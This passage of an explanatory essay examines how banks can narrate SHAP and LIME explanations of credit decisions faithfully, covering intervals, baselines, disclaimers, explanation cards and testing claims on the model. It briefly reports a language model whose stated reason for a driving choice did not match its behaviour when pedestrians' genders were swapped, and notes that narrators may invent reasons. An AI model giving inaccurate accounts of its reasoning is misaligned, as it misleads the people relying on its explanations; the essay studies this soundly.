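*S* is the number of copies already used, *s*² measures the errors of the linear fit, and π̄ is the average weight of the copies. *W* is the desired width, measured from the estimate to one end of the interval, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *S* = 200, *s*² = 0.2, π̄ = 0.5 and *W* = 0.1, the software needs about 415 more copies. Halving *W* raises this to about 2,260.

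Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and comparing them with coefficients from 10,000 copies. On German Credit, the 95% intervals contained the coefficient from 10,000 copies 96.9% of the time for LIME and 89.6% of the time for SHAP. Because both come from the same method, this shows that the intervals predict where the method will settle with a larger sample, but not that the result is true of the model.

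An interval can also miss variation from the choice of background rows, because Kernel SHAP normally uses the same rows for every copy. With the linear loan model and 100 background borrowers, the fit would be exact and the interval would shrink to almost nothing, although another 100 borrowers could reverse the sign for income. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) covers a different uncertainty, from having too little training data. A narration that gives a range therefore has to specify what the range covers.

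Retraining the model can change the reasons too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. Stable here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. A bank therefore cannot promise that its reasons will stay the same after the next update, and can only say which model made the decision.

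### Showing a second explanation

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) provides the best evidence for showing people conflicting explanations. In its experiment, 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the words that supported it. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. The second group followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often, with no significant loss of overall accuracy.

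Another group saw which words counted for and against the prediction according to the first model alone. They relied on its mistakes significantly more than the people who saw two models disagree. In the loan letter, SHAP and LIME explain the same prediction by the same model, so reporting their differences may do less to make readers cautious than reporting that a second model would have approved the loan.

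Reingold and colleagues wanted people to notice bad predictions, whereas the applicant wants to know why the bank made its decision. Two explanations help with that only if the letter explains why they differ.

In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) has language models write a set of explanations and combines them to improve predictions. Li uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true relationships in the data. A set that is faithful in this sense could describe borrowers well and still misdescribe the bank's model.

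### A warning outside the narration

The simplest option is a fixed warning before or after the text. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends considering whether to tell people about rare but serious limitations before they use a feature. But if every letter carries the same warning, readers can't use it to tell a reliable claim about debt from a doubtful one about income.

There is also some evidence that readers pay little attention to disclaimers. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. Position had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. Some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

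This is weak evidence, and the measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, hardly less than the 3.26 from people who saw one at the top. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that a fixed disclaimer may work best on new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore warnings they see repeatedly. A refused applicant may read only one such letter, and so may be less likely than a chatbot user to have learned to ignore the disclaimer.

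### Errors that survive repetition

None of these methods would reliably correct the exact zeros in the home and guarantor example. Every exact SHAP run produces the same zeros, so adding "repeated calculations gave the same result" to the narration would make readers more likely to conclude, falsely, that the home did not matter. LIME with equal weights would give nonzero values, but with the wrong sign.

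Besides the intervals, the method by Slack and colleagues estimates how far the linear fit is from the model's outputs. Here the fit is poor, so the bank would learn from this estimate that something was wrong, but not what to tell the applicant.

Reruns also leave unchanged every choice made before the explanation. In Patel's experiment with coarse bands, SHAP values changed by up to 59 times the variation between runs, while the predictive model's accuracy stayed the same. A range based on reruns would not show this change.

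### Testing the claims on the model

The remedy is to test the narration's claims on the model, as Kim and colleagues did with their AI game players. One run without the home is enough to contradict "your home made no difference", and one run with a lower debt contradicts the paragraph from the outdated loan table.

The test has to match the claim. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk for a missed payment or a past default, but no more for having both. For an applicant with both, removing only one doesn't change the risk, so a careless bank might conclude that neither mattered, but removing both would lower the risk by 20 points. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, but a narration contains only a few claims, and the bank only needs to test those.

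*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) bases a text, the explanation card, on such tests. In its example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan for lack of savings. The card advises saving 100 Deutschmarks, the currency in the dataset. It adds that this advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the decision. The bank has to examine its model to establish each of these limits.

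The card for SHAP is designed for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. The software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age, and records the largest and smallest changes in the model's prediction. The doctor can use the SHAP values to judge how age affects the prediction for such patients only if these two changes are close together. In the home and guarantor example, owning a home adds 1 point for applicants with a guarantor and subtracts 3 points for those without one, so the card would show a wide gap instead of a reassuring zero.

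Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card. They also see a use for the cards under the EU's AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations using them the information needed to interpret the output. The requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027. A small lender that buys its credit model could then base its letters on limits the vendor had tested.

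A broader test asks whether the narration helps someone predict the model's behaviour on similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers. A language model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

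$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 84%, it gains 4 of the 20 possible points, a score of 20%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to keep a car on course rather than swerve, and explained that this avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

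A bank could test its narrations in the same way, using real applicants who differ in one or two features. The paragraph from the outdated table should get a negative score, because readers would expect applicants with less debt to have lower risk. But the score is an average, so it would not show which sentence was false.

Mayne and colleagues found that a language model explained its own answers more informatively than other models did, including stronger ones. They attribute this to self-knowledge. A narrator has no such knowledge of a separate credit model, so the tests matter more.

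### Will the qualifications survive?

A narrator may drop a qualification even if the table includes it, much as "slightly" and "minor" were replaced by a definite ranking in the football narrations. The bank can prevent this by writing the qualifications with templates, as TalkToModel does for its replies, and leaving only the remaining prose to the language model.

Todkar's results give some reason to expect readers to ignore a separate disclaimer. They may be less likely to miss a qualification such as "compared with our current borrowers" within the sentence that gives the reason, but the study did not test qualifications of that kind.

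### Length

The rewritten loan narration has 97 words, against 57 in the original, and narrations of real models would be longer because those models have more features. Readability is a large part of a narration's value, and a narration that nobody can follow has no advantage over a chart. In the study of TalkToModel, 45 healthcare workers answered questions about a diabetes model using either a conversation or a dashboard of charts. Of the questions they attempted, they got 91.8% right with the conversation and 66.1% with the dashboard. The test measured whether they could find and read the explanations, not whether the explanations were true of the model.

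Some detail can wait until a reader asks for it. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-specialists, suggested hiding features below a chosen cut-off and showing detailed scores on demand. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) compares showing people the uncertainty in an attribution with suppressing it. Suppressing it is reasonable for a contribution near zero, but not for a large one whose sign is in doubt.

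The bank can also make fewer claims:

> The model estimates a 45% risk that you will default, compared with an average of 36% for our borrowers. The main reason is your debt of 30,000. If your debt were 20,000, the average for our borrowers, your estimated risk would be 35%.

This has 39 words, fewer than the original. It leaves out income, which accounts for only one point of the difference, so it doesn't have to qualify income's direction. Every remaining claim is true of the model. Length is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, at least when one reason clearly dominates. If five features matter about equally, a short text must omit something important.

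### Using a model that needs no attribution

A bank could avoid much of this work by using a model simple enough to read. Li notes, citing a 2015 comparison, that logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive and widely used in credit scoring. If such a model predicts about as well as a complicated one, it is hard to justify explaining the complicated one with approximations.

Günther and colleagues show that the task is much simpler when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, as the original loan model does. The SHAP value of a feature then depends only on that feature, and if only that feature changes, its SHAP value changes by exactly as much as the prediction. The bank can calculate the SHAP values from the formula without sampling.

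Even with the readable loan model, the bank would have to choose a baseline and name it in the letter, because the sign of income's attribution depends on the baseline. The narrator could still reverse a sign or invent a reason, but the bank could easily check each claim.
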